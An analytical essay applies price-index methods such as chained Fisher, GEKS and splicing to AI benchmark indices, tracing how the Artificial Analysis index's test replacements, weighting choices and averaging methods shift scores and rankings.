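A multilateral index gets round the problem by using the data from every period to compare any two of them. The GEKS method, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, starts with Fisher indices between all pairs of periods. To compare period *t* with period 0, it goes through each available period *r* in turn and takes the geometric mean of the results:

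GEKS(0→*t*) = geometric mean over all *r* of [*F*(0→*r*) × *F*(*r*→*t*)],

where *F* is the Fisher index. Each period ends up with a single price level, so the comparisons are circular by construction.

The time-product dummy method uses a regression instead. It assumes that, apart from random error,

log price = period effect + product effect.

The product effect captures lasting price differences between products, such as coffee always costing more than tea, and the period effect captures the general level of prices. The regression usually gives more weight to products with larger spending shares. The index can still be calculated when some products are missing from some periods, as long as enough products overlap between periods. A product that appears in only one period has no influence on the index, because its product effect can fit its one price exactly.

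Applied to the coffee example with stockpiling, the methods give these results:

| Period | Price of coffee, tea | Packets of coffee, tea | Chained Fisher | GEKS | Time-product dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $1 | 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $0.50, $1 | 30, 5 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.618 |
| 3 | $1, $1 | 2, 10 | 0.905 | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| 4 | $1, $1 | 10, 10 | 0.905 | 1 | 1 |

Both multilateral indices return to 1 in period 4, when prices and quantities are the same as in period 1. But neither equals 1 in period 3, although prices are the same as in period 1. Both therefore fail the identity test, which is the tradeoff for satisfying circularity.

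GEKS relies on comparisons between distant periods, which may have only a few products in common. The time-product dummy method handles turnover better, but it fits exactly only if all prices rise and fall in proportion. Diewert and Shimizu tentatively recommend GEKS when few products enter or leave, and the weighted time-product dummy method when many do and the products are close substitutes.

Each new month of data also changes the estimates for all earlier months, and statistical offices generally aren't allowed to revise a published consumer price index. They therefore calculate new indices for a recent window of months and splice them onto the published series. They can splice at the last month of the old window, its second month, or the middle, or they can average over all the months the old and new windows share. Economists have not agreed on the best choice, and every version reintroduces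 a little drift.

Some simpler remedies avoid multilateral methods. A statistical office can use spending weights from an earlier year, but Diewert (2021) estimates the resulting substitution bias at 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year. It can also drop the weights, but then a product that hardly anyone buys counts as much as a staple.

### How much of this applies to AI

In an AI index, scores replace prices and importance weights replace spending shares. A new test can be linked to an old one only through models tested on both, just as a splice needs a month in which both baskets have prices. Epoch AI links the 41 benchmarks in its index through models tested on several of them, much as a multilateral index links periods through shared products.

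AI researchers have some advantages over price statisticians. They are free to revise their indices. They can also often run an old model on a new test, whereas nobody can go back to 2010 and offer shoppers a product that didn't exist yet. But this helps less when the test is too hard for the old model. If the old model scores zero, the ratio of the new score to the old one is undefined, much as an infinite reservation price gives no usable price ratio.

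The weights are a more serious problem. When a household spends $15 on coffee and $5 on tea, its spending is evidence of how much it values each. A 10% weight on a physics benchmark reflects only a decision by the people who maintain the index. Diewert's theoretical case for superlative indices depends on households minimising their costs, and nobody chooses a combination of benchmark scores that way. A Fisher-style average of the old-weight and new-weight versions of an AI index would still treat the two periods evenly, but no theory shows that it approximates a true rate of progress.

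Weights in an AI index also tend to change for a different reason than those in a price index. Shoppers buy more of a good when it becomes relatively cheap, whereas the maintainers of an AI index usually reduce the weight on a test, or drop it, once models have saturated it. The new weights may not reflect which abilities have become more useful.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built a chained index of AI progress. They used a database of results for 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The database starts in 1998, and its first recorded improvements are from 2004. For each day, they calculated the average proportional improvement on previous records, scaled it by how many tests had improved, and multiplied these daily changes together. Tests with more submitted results counted for more, so the weights reflect how much attention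 researchers paid to a test, which can be quite different from its practical importance.

Their index grew exponentially, doubling around every 2.5 to 3 years, but the rate depends partly on how researchers reported their results. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, while the same result reported as a fall in error rate from 10% to 5% counts as a 50% improvement. The rate also depends on how many papers the progress is spread across. If one paper reduces the error from 10% to 5%, that test contributes a factor of 1.5 before weighting and scaling. If one paper reduces it to 7.5% and another to 5%, the test contributes 1.25 × 1.33, or about 1.67. Two fields could therefore make the same total progress and get different results because one published more often.

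A chained AI index can fail circularity, meaning that it disagrees with a direct comparison of two periods, even when no score ever falls. The most obvious symptom of chain drift is an index that doesn't return to 1 when everything it measures has returned to its starting level. An AI index could never show this symptom, because the frontier is the best score so far and can't fall and then recover as the price of coffee can. A better check would compare two models from distant periods directly, on tests that both have taken, and see whether the chained index gives the same result.

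The ambiguity between success and failure rates is a general one. Prices have a natural zero, and changing the unit from packets to kilograms leaves every price ratio the same. A percentage score has limits at both ends, and ratios of success rates behave differently from ratios of failure rates. The hypothetical models A, B and C scored 40, 80 and 90 on the easy test and 2, 10 and 50 on the hard one, and their simple average rose steadily. Other equally weighted averages of the same scores give different results:

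| Measure | Model A to B | Model B to C | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (geometric mean of ratios) | × 3.16 | × 2.37 | slows |
| Failure rate (geometric mean of ratios) | × 0.55 | × 0.53 | speeds up slightly |
| Log-odds of success (average gain) | + 1.74 | + 1.50 | slows slightly |

The log-odds of success, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for a score *s*, treat success and failure symmetrically and have no upper limit. They also allow a regression like the time-product dummy regression, with a model effect and a test effect in place of the period and product effects. Item response models develop this idea.

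Log-odds do not solve the problem of units, though. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Those are equal steps in log-odds, but they needn't be equal gains in mathematical ability. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% also have infinite log-odds. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, moves these scores inward by 0.1 percentage points, so 100% becomes 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. Moving it by 0.01 points instead would give 9.2, so the measured gain from reaching 100% depends heavily on the size of the adjustment, which is arbitrary.

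The last difference is that developers can train towards the tests in the basket. A shop that cuts the price of coffee because coffee is in the price index has still made coffee cheaper, which is part of what the index is meant to measure. A benchmark score is only evidence of a wider ability, and training on the benchmark's questions weakens that evidence because it can raise the score without making the model better at other tasks. The Laspeyres, Fisher and GEKS formulas all take the recorded values as given, so none of them can correct for this. Zhu found that removing six benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged but substantially altered the measured distances between them, on which an index of progress depends.

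## What happens to an AI index when its tests are replaced?

In January 2026 the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 because the company had replaced three of the index's ten tests and changed the weights, not because any model had got worse. The company has revised the index more than a dozen times since January 2024 and publishes a history of the changes, so their effects are unusually easy to follow.

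### From version 1.0 to version 5.0.1

According to Artificial Analysis's version history, versions 1.0 to 1.3 of its index lasted until February 2025, and version 2.0 lasted until that August. Changes then came faster. Version 2.1, which added the 2025 edition of the AIME (an American mathematics contest), lasted one day. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, had ten tests, and none of them remains unchanged in version 5.0, released in October 2026.

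| Test in version 3.0 | Subject | Last version | Successor in version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 3.0 | none |
| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | 3.0 | none |
| AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 3.0 | none |
| IFBench | following instructions | 4.0 | none |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | work in a computer terminal | 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | customer service | 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
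| GPQA Diamond | advanced science | 4.1.1 | none |
| AA-LCR | long documents | 4.3.2 | none |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 4.3.2 | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 4.3.2 | HLE-Diamond |

HLE-Diamond is the closest the new index comes to keeping an old test. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

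In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis also changed or removed the three tests it had added in version 4.0. It dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, revised the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience, and replaced the physics test CritPt with the hard part of its second edition. By October, it had dropped, replaced or revised every test in the January 2026 basket. Tests that were new or revised since version 4.3.2 made up 65% of version 5.0's weight.

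Artificial Analysis changed its index mostly to keep distinguishing between current models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, it shifted weight towards tasks that take many steps with software tools and removed IFBench because the test no longer distinguished the leading models. It removed GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. To make the index harder to game, the company also raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0.

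These are good reasons for someone choosing a model today. But the June announcement also described the index as a way to track AI progress, and the revisions made it much less useful for that.

### Breaks in the scores

Here are the highest published scores under successive versions:

| Version | Date | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | late 2025 | 73 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
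| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| 4.0 | 9 June 2026 | 64.9 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 58 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

A plot of the published scores would show AI getting worse over most of a year, even though each new leading model was stronger than the last. The fall at version 4.0 shows up in the scores of a single model, GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a small news site, lists it at 73 under version 3.0, and The Decoder, another news site, ranks it first under version 4.0, where the top models peaked at 50. VentureBeat described the drop as a deliberate recalibration to leave room for future improvement.

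Revisions also changed who was ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, released on 4 September. Later that month, Artificial Analysis had the two tied at 53 on version 4.3. Only two tests had changed, with a combined weight of 15%. On one of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. At a weight of 10%, that difference gives Astra 0.7 index points relative to Fable 5.1, enough to affect the ranking when the leaders are this close.

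Artificial Analysis (2026) said in its version 4.2 announcement that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5. One online commenter objected to the timing, saying that the update gave OpenAI a boost and would have looked better before the Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 releases. The commenter didn't allege anything improper and acknowledged that the company could say there was no perfect time. I think the objection has some merit, because a maintainer who picks tests after seeing how models score on them can know in advance which developer will gain.

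The comparison between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models was even less stable. On 15 September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a report in which the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points. The report's data ended on 1 September. By the time Tom's Hardware published *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*, the index had moved to version 4.3, which used different tests.

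Version 5.0 then widened the gap from 3 points to 12, as IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had promised to release the model's weights but hadn't yet done so. Among models that people could download, the best score was 32, which was 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

IT之家 attributes the change from 3 to 12 points partly to the private tests, which remove gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions. That may be part of the cause, but some of the largest differences are on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond against 68% for Opus 5.5, and that test, weighted at 10%, contributes 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also public, Kimi scored 34% against 63% for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Kimi came first on another public test, Terminal-Bench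 4.0. A model tuned to older public tests can still score poorly on a new one, so these results don't rule out IT之家's explanation, but they suggest that the change in subject matter also had a large effect.

### A splice with real scores

Splicing across one of these breaks requires a model scored under both versions, and there are usually several. Six models have published scores under both 4.0 and 4.1. The 4.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), except the one for Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored on its release in June, a week before the change.

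The linking factor is a model's score on the new tests divided by its score on the old ones. Dividing a later score on the new tests by this factor puts it on the old scale. The last column shows the result for Claude Opus 5's August score of 63.

| Linking model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Linking factor | Opus 5 on the 4.0 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 0.92 | 68 |
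| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 0.92 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 0.85 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | 0.81 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 0.80 | 79 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 0.78 | 81 |

The previous record on the version 4.0 scale was Fable 5's 64.9. So between June and August the frontier advanced by about 3 points if Fable 5 is the link, and by about 16 if MiMo-V2.5-Pro is. (The August score includes a small grading change, but that moved most models by less than a point.)

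The factors differ because the models had different strengths, and some of those strengths count for more in the new version. GPT-5.5's lead over the best open model grew from 6 points to 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from two points behind Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro to ahead of both. Google's closed Gemini model lost a larger share of its score than DeepSeek did, so the difference between open and closed models doesn't fully explain the changes.

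The models nearest the frontier are probably the sensible links for tracking it, and here the top two give nearly the same factor. Averaging over all six models gives a factor of 0.84 and puts Opus 5 at about 75, but that average depends on which models are in the list. Adding more models like Kimi K2.6 would raise the estimate.

Longer splices run into the limits of a percentage scale. Linking each version through a leading model, and treating versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 as one, carries the frontier of September 2026 back to the version 3.0 scale:

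73 × (64.9/50) × (63/60) × (53/51) ≈ 103.

The three ratios are the gain from GPT-5.2 to Fable 5 on version 4.0, from Fable 5 to Opus 5 on version 4.1, and from Opus 5 to the September leaders on version 4.3. The result is impossible because it exceeds 100, the maximum score on version 3.0. Adding the gains in points instead gives 73 + 14.9 + 3 + 2 = 92.9, which is a possible score. But this assumes that a point on the hard new tests is worth the same as a point on the old ones, and nothing in the data supports that.

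The move from version 4.3 to 5.0 has the same problem. The open model GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 on version 4.3, since GLM-5.3 Flash ranked below it with 42, and 32 on version 5.0, so its linking factor is at most about 0.76. Kimi K3.1 Pro's factor can be roughly compared with that of Claude Opus 5.5 using the published gaps. If these two models were behind both the 3-point gap and the 12-point gap, and the leader's earlier score was in the 50s, Kimi's factor was about 16% lower. A splice through Kimi would then show correspondingly more frontier progress afterwards than a splice through Opus 5.5.

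Older models soon stop being usable as links between versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and the third-highest Kimi entry at 17. Kimi K2.6, which scored 54 in April, must either have no score on the current version or have scored 17 or less.

### Changes that keep the test's name

Some revisions keep the same tests but change how Artificial Analysis runs or grades them. Many of the tests have open-ended answers, and another AI model decides whether each answer matches the correct one. In August 2026 the company replaced three of these graders, including OpenAI's old GPT-4o, with a newer model that agreed well with human judgment. It also updated the customer-service test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

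The affected tests made up 44% of the index, so Muse Spark's average score on them must have risen by about six percentage points, even though the model had not changed. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had been just one point apart.

The company can't always avoid these changes. During version 4.0 it had to replace two graders because their developer, Google, was retiring them. Keeping an AI-graded test exactly as it was requires a grader that stays available.

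Loosening a test's time or turn limits can also raise a model's score without any change in the model. SciCode's automatic checks used to stop a program after 60 seconds, so slow but correct code counted as a failure. Version 4.2 raised the limit to 300 seconds. In GDPval-AA, version 4.1 raised the number of turns a model could take from 100 to 250, so a model that used to run out of turns could now finish.

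Ratings based on comparisons have another moving part. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, AI judges compare the work of two models, and a formula turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Only the differences between Elo ratings mean anything, so someone has to fix one rating as an anchor. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000. It converts each rating to an index score by the formula

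(Elo − 500) / 2000,

with limits at 0 and 1, and gives the result a weight of 15%. If the company had set the anchor at 1100 instead, nearly every model's index score would be 0.75 points higher.

The company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so old scores don't drift as new competitors arrive. But it reserves the right to change the reference values as models improve, and it has already changed the statistical model behind the ratings and the panel of judges once each. GDPval-AA's anchor moved from human experts at 1000 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 before the test left the index.

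The company's site shows one consistent version of the index, but news stories and reports keep the old numbers. Raschka records the date of every data pull because two scores for the same model may come from different versions of the index.

### New tests that current models fail

When the best models score near the top of an index, its maintainers look for tests on which those models do badly. Some tests are made by selecting questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tested proposed questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong.

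Discarding the questions that existing models answer correctly makes the first scores on a new test too low. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and its errors are random from one attempt to the next. The test-writers discard the 300 or so it gets right and keep the other 700, so its score on the finished test is 0%. On a second attempt it would get about 30% without having improved. At the other extreme, if the model knows 300 of the answers and can never get the rest, its second score is also zero. Real models are somewhere between these cases, so part of the early rise on such a test comes from this filtering. The filtering also lowers scores most for the models used to do it, which can put them behind rivals of equal ability.

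Replacing saturated tests with hard ones also affects the measured trend, even without any filtering of individual questions. Take the hypothetical models A, B and C from earlier, which scored 40, 80 and 90 on an easy test and 2, 10 and 50 on a hard one. A maintainer uses the easy test until model B has nearly mastered it, then switches to the hard one and adds up the points gained:

40 (from A to B, easy test) + 40 (from B to C, hard test) = 80.

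But from A to C, the gain is only 50 points on the easy test and 48 on the hard one. The spliced series shows a larger gain than either because it includes each test's period of rapid improvement and leaves out its slow one. An index whose maintainers always switch tests at the best time for ranking models could therefore show fast, steady progress for years, regardless of what any single test would have shown.

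### Replacing tests by a fixed rule

A maintainer could instead decide in advance how tests enter and leave the index. Douglas and Verstyuk defined several versions of their chained index with this in mind. The two main kinds, the expanding index and the renewing index, differ in how long an old test counts.

On a given day, let *Zᵢ* be the proportional improvement on the previous record for test *i*. Let *n* be the number of tests with a new record that day, *N* the number of tests with any result so far, and *M* the number that joined during the past 365 days. In the simplest, equally weighted form, growth on that day is

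expanding index: (Σ*Zᵢ*/*n*) × (*n*/*N*) = Σ*Zᵢ*/*N*,

renewing index: (Σ*Zᵢ*/*n*) × (*n*/*M*) = Σ*Zᵢ*/*M*.

Each index is the running product of 1 plus the daily growth. The activity-weighted versions use an average weighted by the number of results submitted on each test, instead of the simple average Σ*Zᵢ*/*n*.

Suppose there are 1,000 tests, 200 of which were added in the past year, and scores on ten of those 200 rise by an average of 20% in one day. The expanding index grows by 0.2 × 10/1,000, or 0.2%. The renewing index grows by 0.2 × 10/200, or 1%.

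Saturated tests never leave the expanding index. They can't produce new records but still count towards *N*, so the index's growth tends towards zero as they accumulate, even if models are improving quickly on everything else. Douglas and Verstyuk prefer the activity-weighted renewing index because obsolete tests eventually stop affecting it. Neither index has a sudden break like the fall from 73 to 50, since adding a test changes the growth rate but not the level.

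But the renewing index depends heavily on how many tests researchers create. If they had added only 50 tests in the past year, the same ten improvements would have raised the index by 4%, so a drop in benchmark creation would look like faster AI progress. The formula also counts new records on old tests in the numerator but leaves those tests out of *M*, so it isn't an average over any particular basket.

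The choice between a renewing and an expanding index probably makes a large difference to their headline result, that the activity-weighted renewing index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. Their database grew from 50 tests in 2009 to 8,858 in late 2024, or about 40% a year. If growth had been steady, *N* would have been about 3.5 times *M* throughout, and the expanding index would have grown about 3.5 times more slowly, doubling roughly every nine to ten years. That is close to the ten years that Douglas and Verstyuk found for AI papers and patents.

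## How should the tests in a basket be weighted and averaged?

After choosing the tests for an index, a maintainer can combine the scores in many ways. Computer engineers argued about which method to use in the 1980s, when buyers wanted a single number for a machine's speed. Suppose machine A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine B runs each in 20 seconds.

| | Machine A | Machine B | B's time ÷ A's | A's time ÷ B's |
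|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 s | 20 s | 2 | 0.5 |
| Program 2 | 40 s | 20 s | 0.5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 25 s | 20 s | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 20 s | 20 s | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean of *n* numbers is their sum divided by *n*, and the geometric mean is the *n*th root of their product. When either machine A or machine B is the reference, the arithmetic mean of the ratios makes the other look 25% slower. The geometric mean makes them equal whichever machine is the reference.

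### The case for and against the geometric mean

In 1986 Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that engineers should use the geometric mean for results expressed relative to a reference machine. The choice of reference then has no effect on comparisons. If *aᵢ*, *bᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the times that machines A, B and the reference take on program *i*, and GM is the geometric mean, then

GM(*aᵢ*/*rᵢ*) / GM(*bᵢ*/*rᵢ*) = GM(*aᵢ*) / GM(*bᵢ*).

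The reference times cancel. They don't cancel in an arithmetic mean of ratios.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because users care about how long their work takes. Machine A needs 50 seconds in total for both programs and machine B needs 40, so B is faster for anyone who runs each program equally often. In Smith's more extreme example, one computer takes 1 and 1,000 seconds on two programs and another takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the first takes about nine times as long in total. Smith recommends adding up the times, weighted by how often people run each program, before dividing by the reference machine's total.

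Smith is right when the programs and their weights match a real workload. But the length of a test program is often arbitrary. If program 1 were ten times longer, the totals would be 140 seconds for A and 220 for B, and A would come out faster. Their geometric means would still be equal. The geometric mean suits a sample of programs with no natural weights, where halving the time on any one of them should count the same.

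For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of total time is the share of a workload it completes. If 70% of a company's requests are like test 1 and 30% are like test 2, the arithmetic mean with those weights estimates the share of requests the model will handle correctly. A geometric mean of success rates has no such interpretation, and a single zero reduces it to zero, even for a model with perfect scores on nine other tests. So the arithmetic mean is the better choice for percentage scores when the weights describe real work. Without such weights, there is no strong reason to prefer either mean.

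### How SPEC replaces its basket

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose members include competing chip makers, has used the geometric mean since its first set of tests. For each program, testers divide a reference machine's time by the tested system's time, and the geometric mean of these ratios is the system's score. In one of SPEC's examples, the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds and the tested system about 2,956, for a ratio of 12.70. *The SPEC Benchmarks* describes the first set, released in October 1989, as ten programs with a VAX 11/780 minicomputer as the reference machine. The current suite, SPEC CPU 2026, uses a server with a 2019 processor.

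SPEC replaces its tests much less often than AI testers do. SPEC (2017) released the previous suite after more than ten years without a major update, and that suite lasted nine years. Speed ratios have no ceiling because a processor can always run a program faster, but the tests still age as software changes and machines gain cores and memory. For the new suite, SPEC (2026) chose 38 of the more than 70 applications it considered and made 52 benchmarks from them.

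SPEC keeps the two scales separate when it changes suites. Three months after announcing the new suite, it began requiring any new result on the old suite to be accompanied by results on the new one. After six months, it stopped publishing results on the old suite. It offers no formula for converting scores between the two, because the programs, data and rules differ. Even programs that appear in both suites have new workloads or newer code.

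ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* compares scores on the new suite and its predecessor for three systems, with chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. On integer programs running one copy at a time, the new scores were 55–58% of the old ones. On floating-point programs, the new score was 54% of the old one for the Intel system but only 46% for the NVIDIA system. Much of the overall drop comes from the new suite's faster reference machine, but that can't explain the difference between systems. If the NVIDIA system were used to link the old and new floating-point series, values after the switch would be about 17% higher than if the Intel system were used. The models that link versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index disagree in a similar way, though SPEC has the advantage of facing this problem only about once a decade.

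### Counting one skill several times

SPEC left out some programs because they added little information beyond the others. AI baskets often keep such tests, so weighting every test equally gives more weight to skills that several tests measure. Suppose model D scores 80 on a coding test and 40 on a writing test, and model E scores 50 and 75. Model E has the higher average, 62.5 to 60. If the tester adds a second coding test with the same scores, model D leads by about 67 to 58.

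*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found this kind of double counting among 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world. Two of them measured pointing to places in images, so pointing had a sixth of the weight and reasoning about space in videos had a twelfth, although nobody had decided that pointing was twice as important.

Tests often overlap in what they measure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A single underlying factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores between systems, but only 32.0% at the level of individual tasks, partly because individual results are noisier. *BenchScope* (2026), which covers 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 models, cites several other studies that found far fewer independent abilities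 in test suites than their lists of tasks suggest.

A common remedy is to average related tests first and then give each group equal weight. Each test's weight then depends on how the tests are grouped, and tests in different groups can require the same skill. Artificial Analysis, for example, puts Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its coding category and Terminal-Bench-Science in its science category. Both require a model to use a computer terminal, and together they make up a quarter of the index.

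Weighting tests by group instead of individually doesn't always change the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026) scores AI models on long financial tasks with nine measures, six of which depend on an AI judge and three on fixed rules. A simple average gives the judged measures 67% of the weight. Giving the two groups equal weight changed the order of only about 1% of model pairs.

Removing overlapping tests can also discard information about progress. The easy and hard tests in the earlier example ranked models A, B and C identically, so one of them would look redundant in an audit based on rankings. But the two tests showed opposite trends, so the choice of which one to remove would determine which trend the index showed.

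Even with a fixed weight, a test has less effect on the ranking as models saturate it. A maintainer could rescale each test by the spread of its scores, but that spread depends on which models are compared, so the scale would change as models were added or removed.

### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which predates today's AI models, showed how much the winner could depend on the choice of tests. It used the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Across those choices, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three.

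Another of their examples was Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they ranked separately. Averaging rewards all-round performance, which may not be what a user with one task needs.

A few tests can dominate an average. On a set of 46 Atari video games, researchers usually divide a program's score by a human player's. Programs score far above humans in a few games, such as Atlantis, and those games largely determine the arithmetic mean. Researchers increasingly report the median for this reason, though the median and the mean can rank programs differently.

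Many of the 55 language models were variations on one design, and small changes in the tests' weights can easily reorder models that are nearly equal. The results are therefore a reason for caution about rankings of closely matched models, but they don't suggest that choosing different tasks would put a model from 2021 ahead of one from 2026.

### Tests as voters

Economists and political scientists have long studied a similar problem in elections, where a voting rule combines many people's rankings into one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies this field, called social choice theory, by treating tests as voters and models as candidates.

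Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.

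Benchmarks that rank models by their average win rate break the last condition. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, counting every opponent on every test. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then add a fourth model, S.

| Number of tests | Order before S | Order after S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
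| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S arrives, P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. Afterwards Q has 19 wins, P has 16 and R has 9. (The paper gives P 17, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same either way.) Q is now ahead of P, although their order on each test is unchanged. Win rates from 2023 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, because the opponents have changed.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because an average depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Adding S can't change P's average score. Zhang and Hardt therefore used another way to test averages on seven benchmarks. They simulated replacing some of each test's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that test. They used an algorithm to search for the mixture of replacements that would disturb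 the overall ranking most. They then compared the disturbance with the benchmark's diversity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much its tests disagree about the ranking.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reordered pairs was 0.96. Another test added weaker models to eleven benchmarks that use win rates, to measure how far the order of the top fifth could change. The correlation there was 0.61. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more.

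Part of this tradeoff is mathematically necessary. If all the tests rank the models in the same order, no set of positive weights can change that order, and the more the tests disagree, the more the weights matter. For a benchmark that averages scores, adding random answers to a test has the same effect on the ranking as reducing its weight. Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant, but a large change in weights is a substantive decision about what the benchmark measures. They allowed the algorithm to cut a test's weight by 99% or more, so the table shows worst cases. A milder version is more worrying, because reasonable people could easily disagree about weights by a factor of two. When every test kept at least half its original answers, the algorithm could still reorder 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model by 45% of the leaderboard's length.

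In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined when the voting problems arise in practice, using results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treated measures of accuracy, running time and answer length as voters, and compared each pair of models by majority vote. On formal logic, this produced a cycle in which GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. By searching through sets of three measures, they found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

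But when they tried many small groups of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Voting therefore works best when the measures are so similar that they rarely disagree, which fits Zhang and Hardt's tradeoff.

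The method of averaging also affects how easily a developer can game the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculated how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to target in training to move a model into first place. The median was 16 of the 57 subjects when the ranking used mean scores, 29 with majority voting and 44.5 with average win rates. Win rates are harder to game because a huge gain on one subject counts only as a win over each opponent. For the same reason, they can't measure how much a model has improved.

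### Can the economy supply the weights?

An AI index could take its weights from what employers and clients pay for different kinds of work, just as a price index takes its weights from household spending. Two groups of researchers took steps toward this in 2025.

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. Within them, it chose 44 occupations with large total wages and mostly digital work, such as lawyers, nurses and software developers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December.

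The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The projects took people more than 6,000 hours in total, and clients paid over $140,000 for them. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

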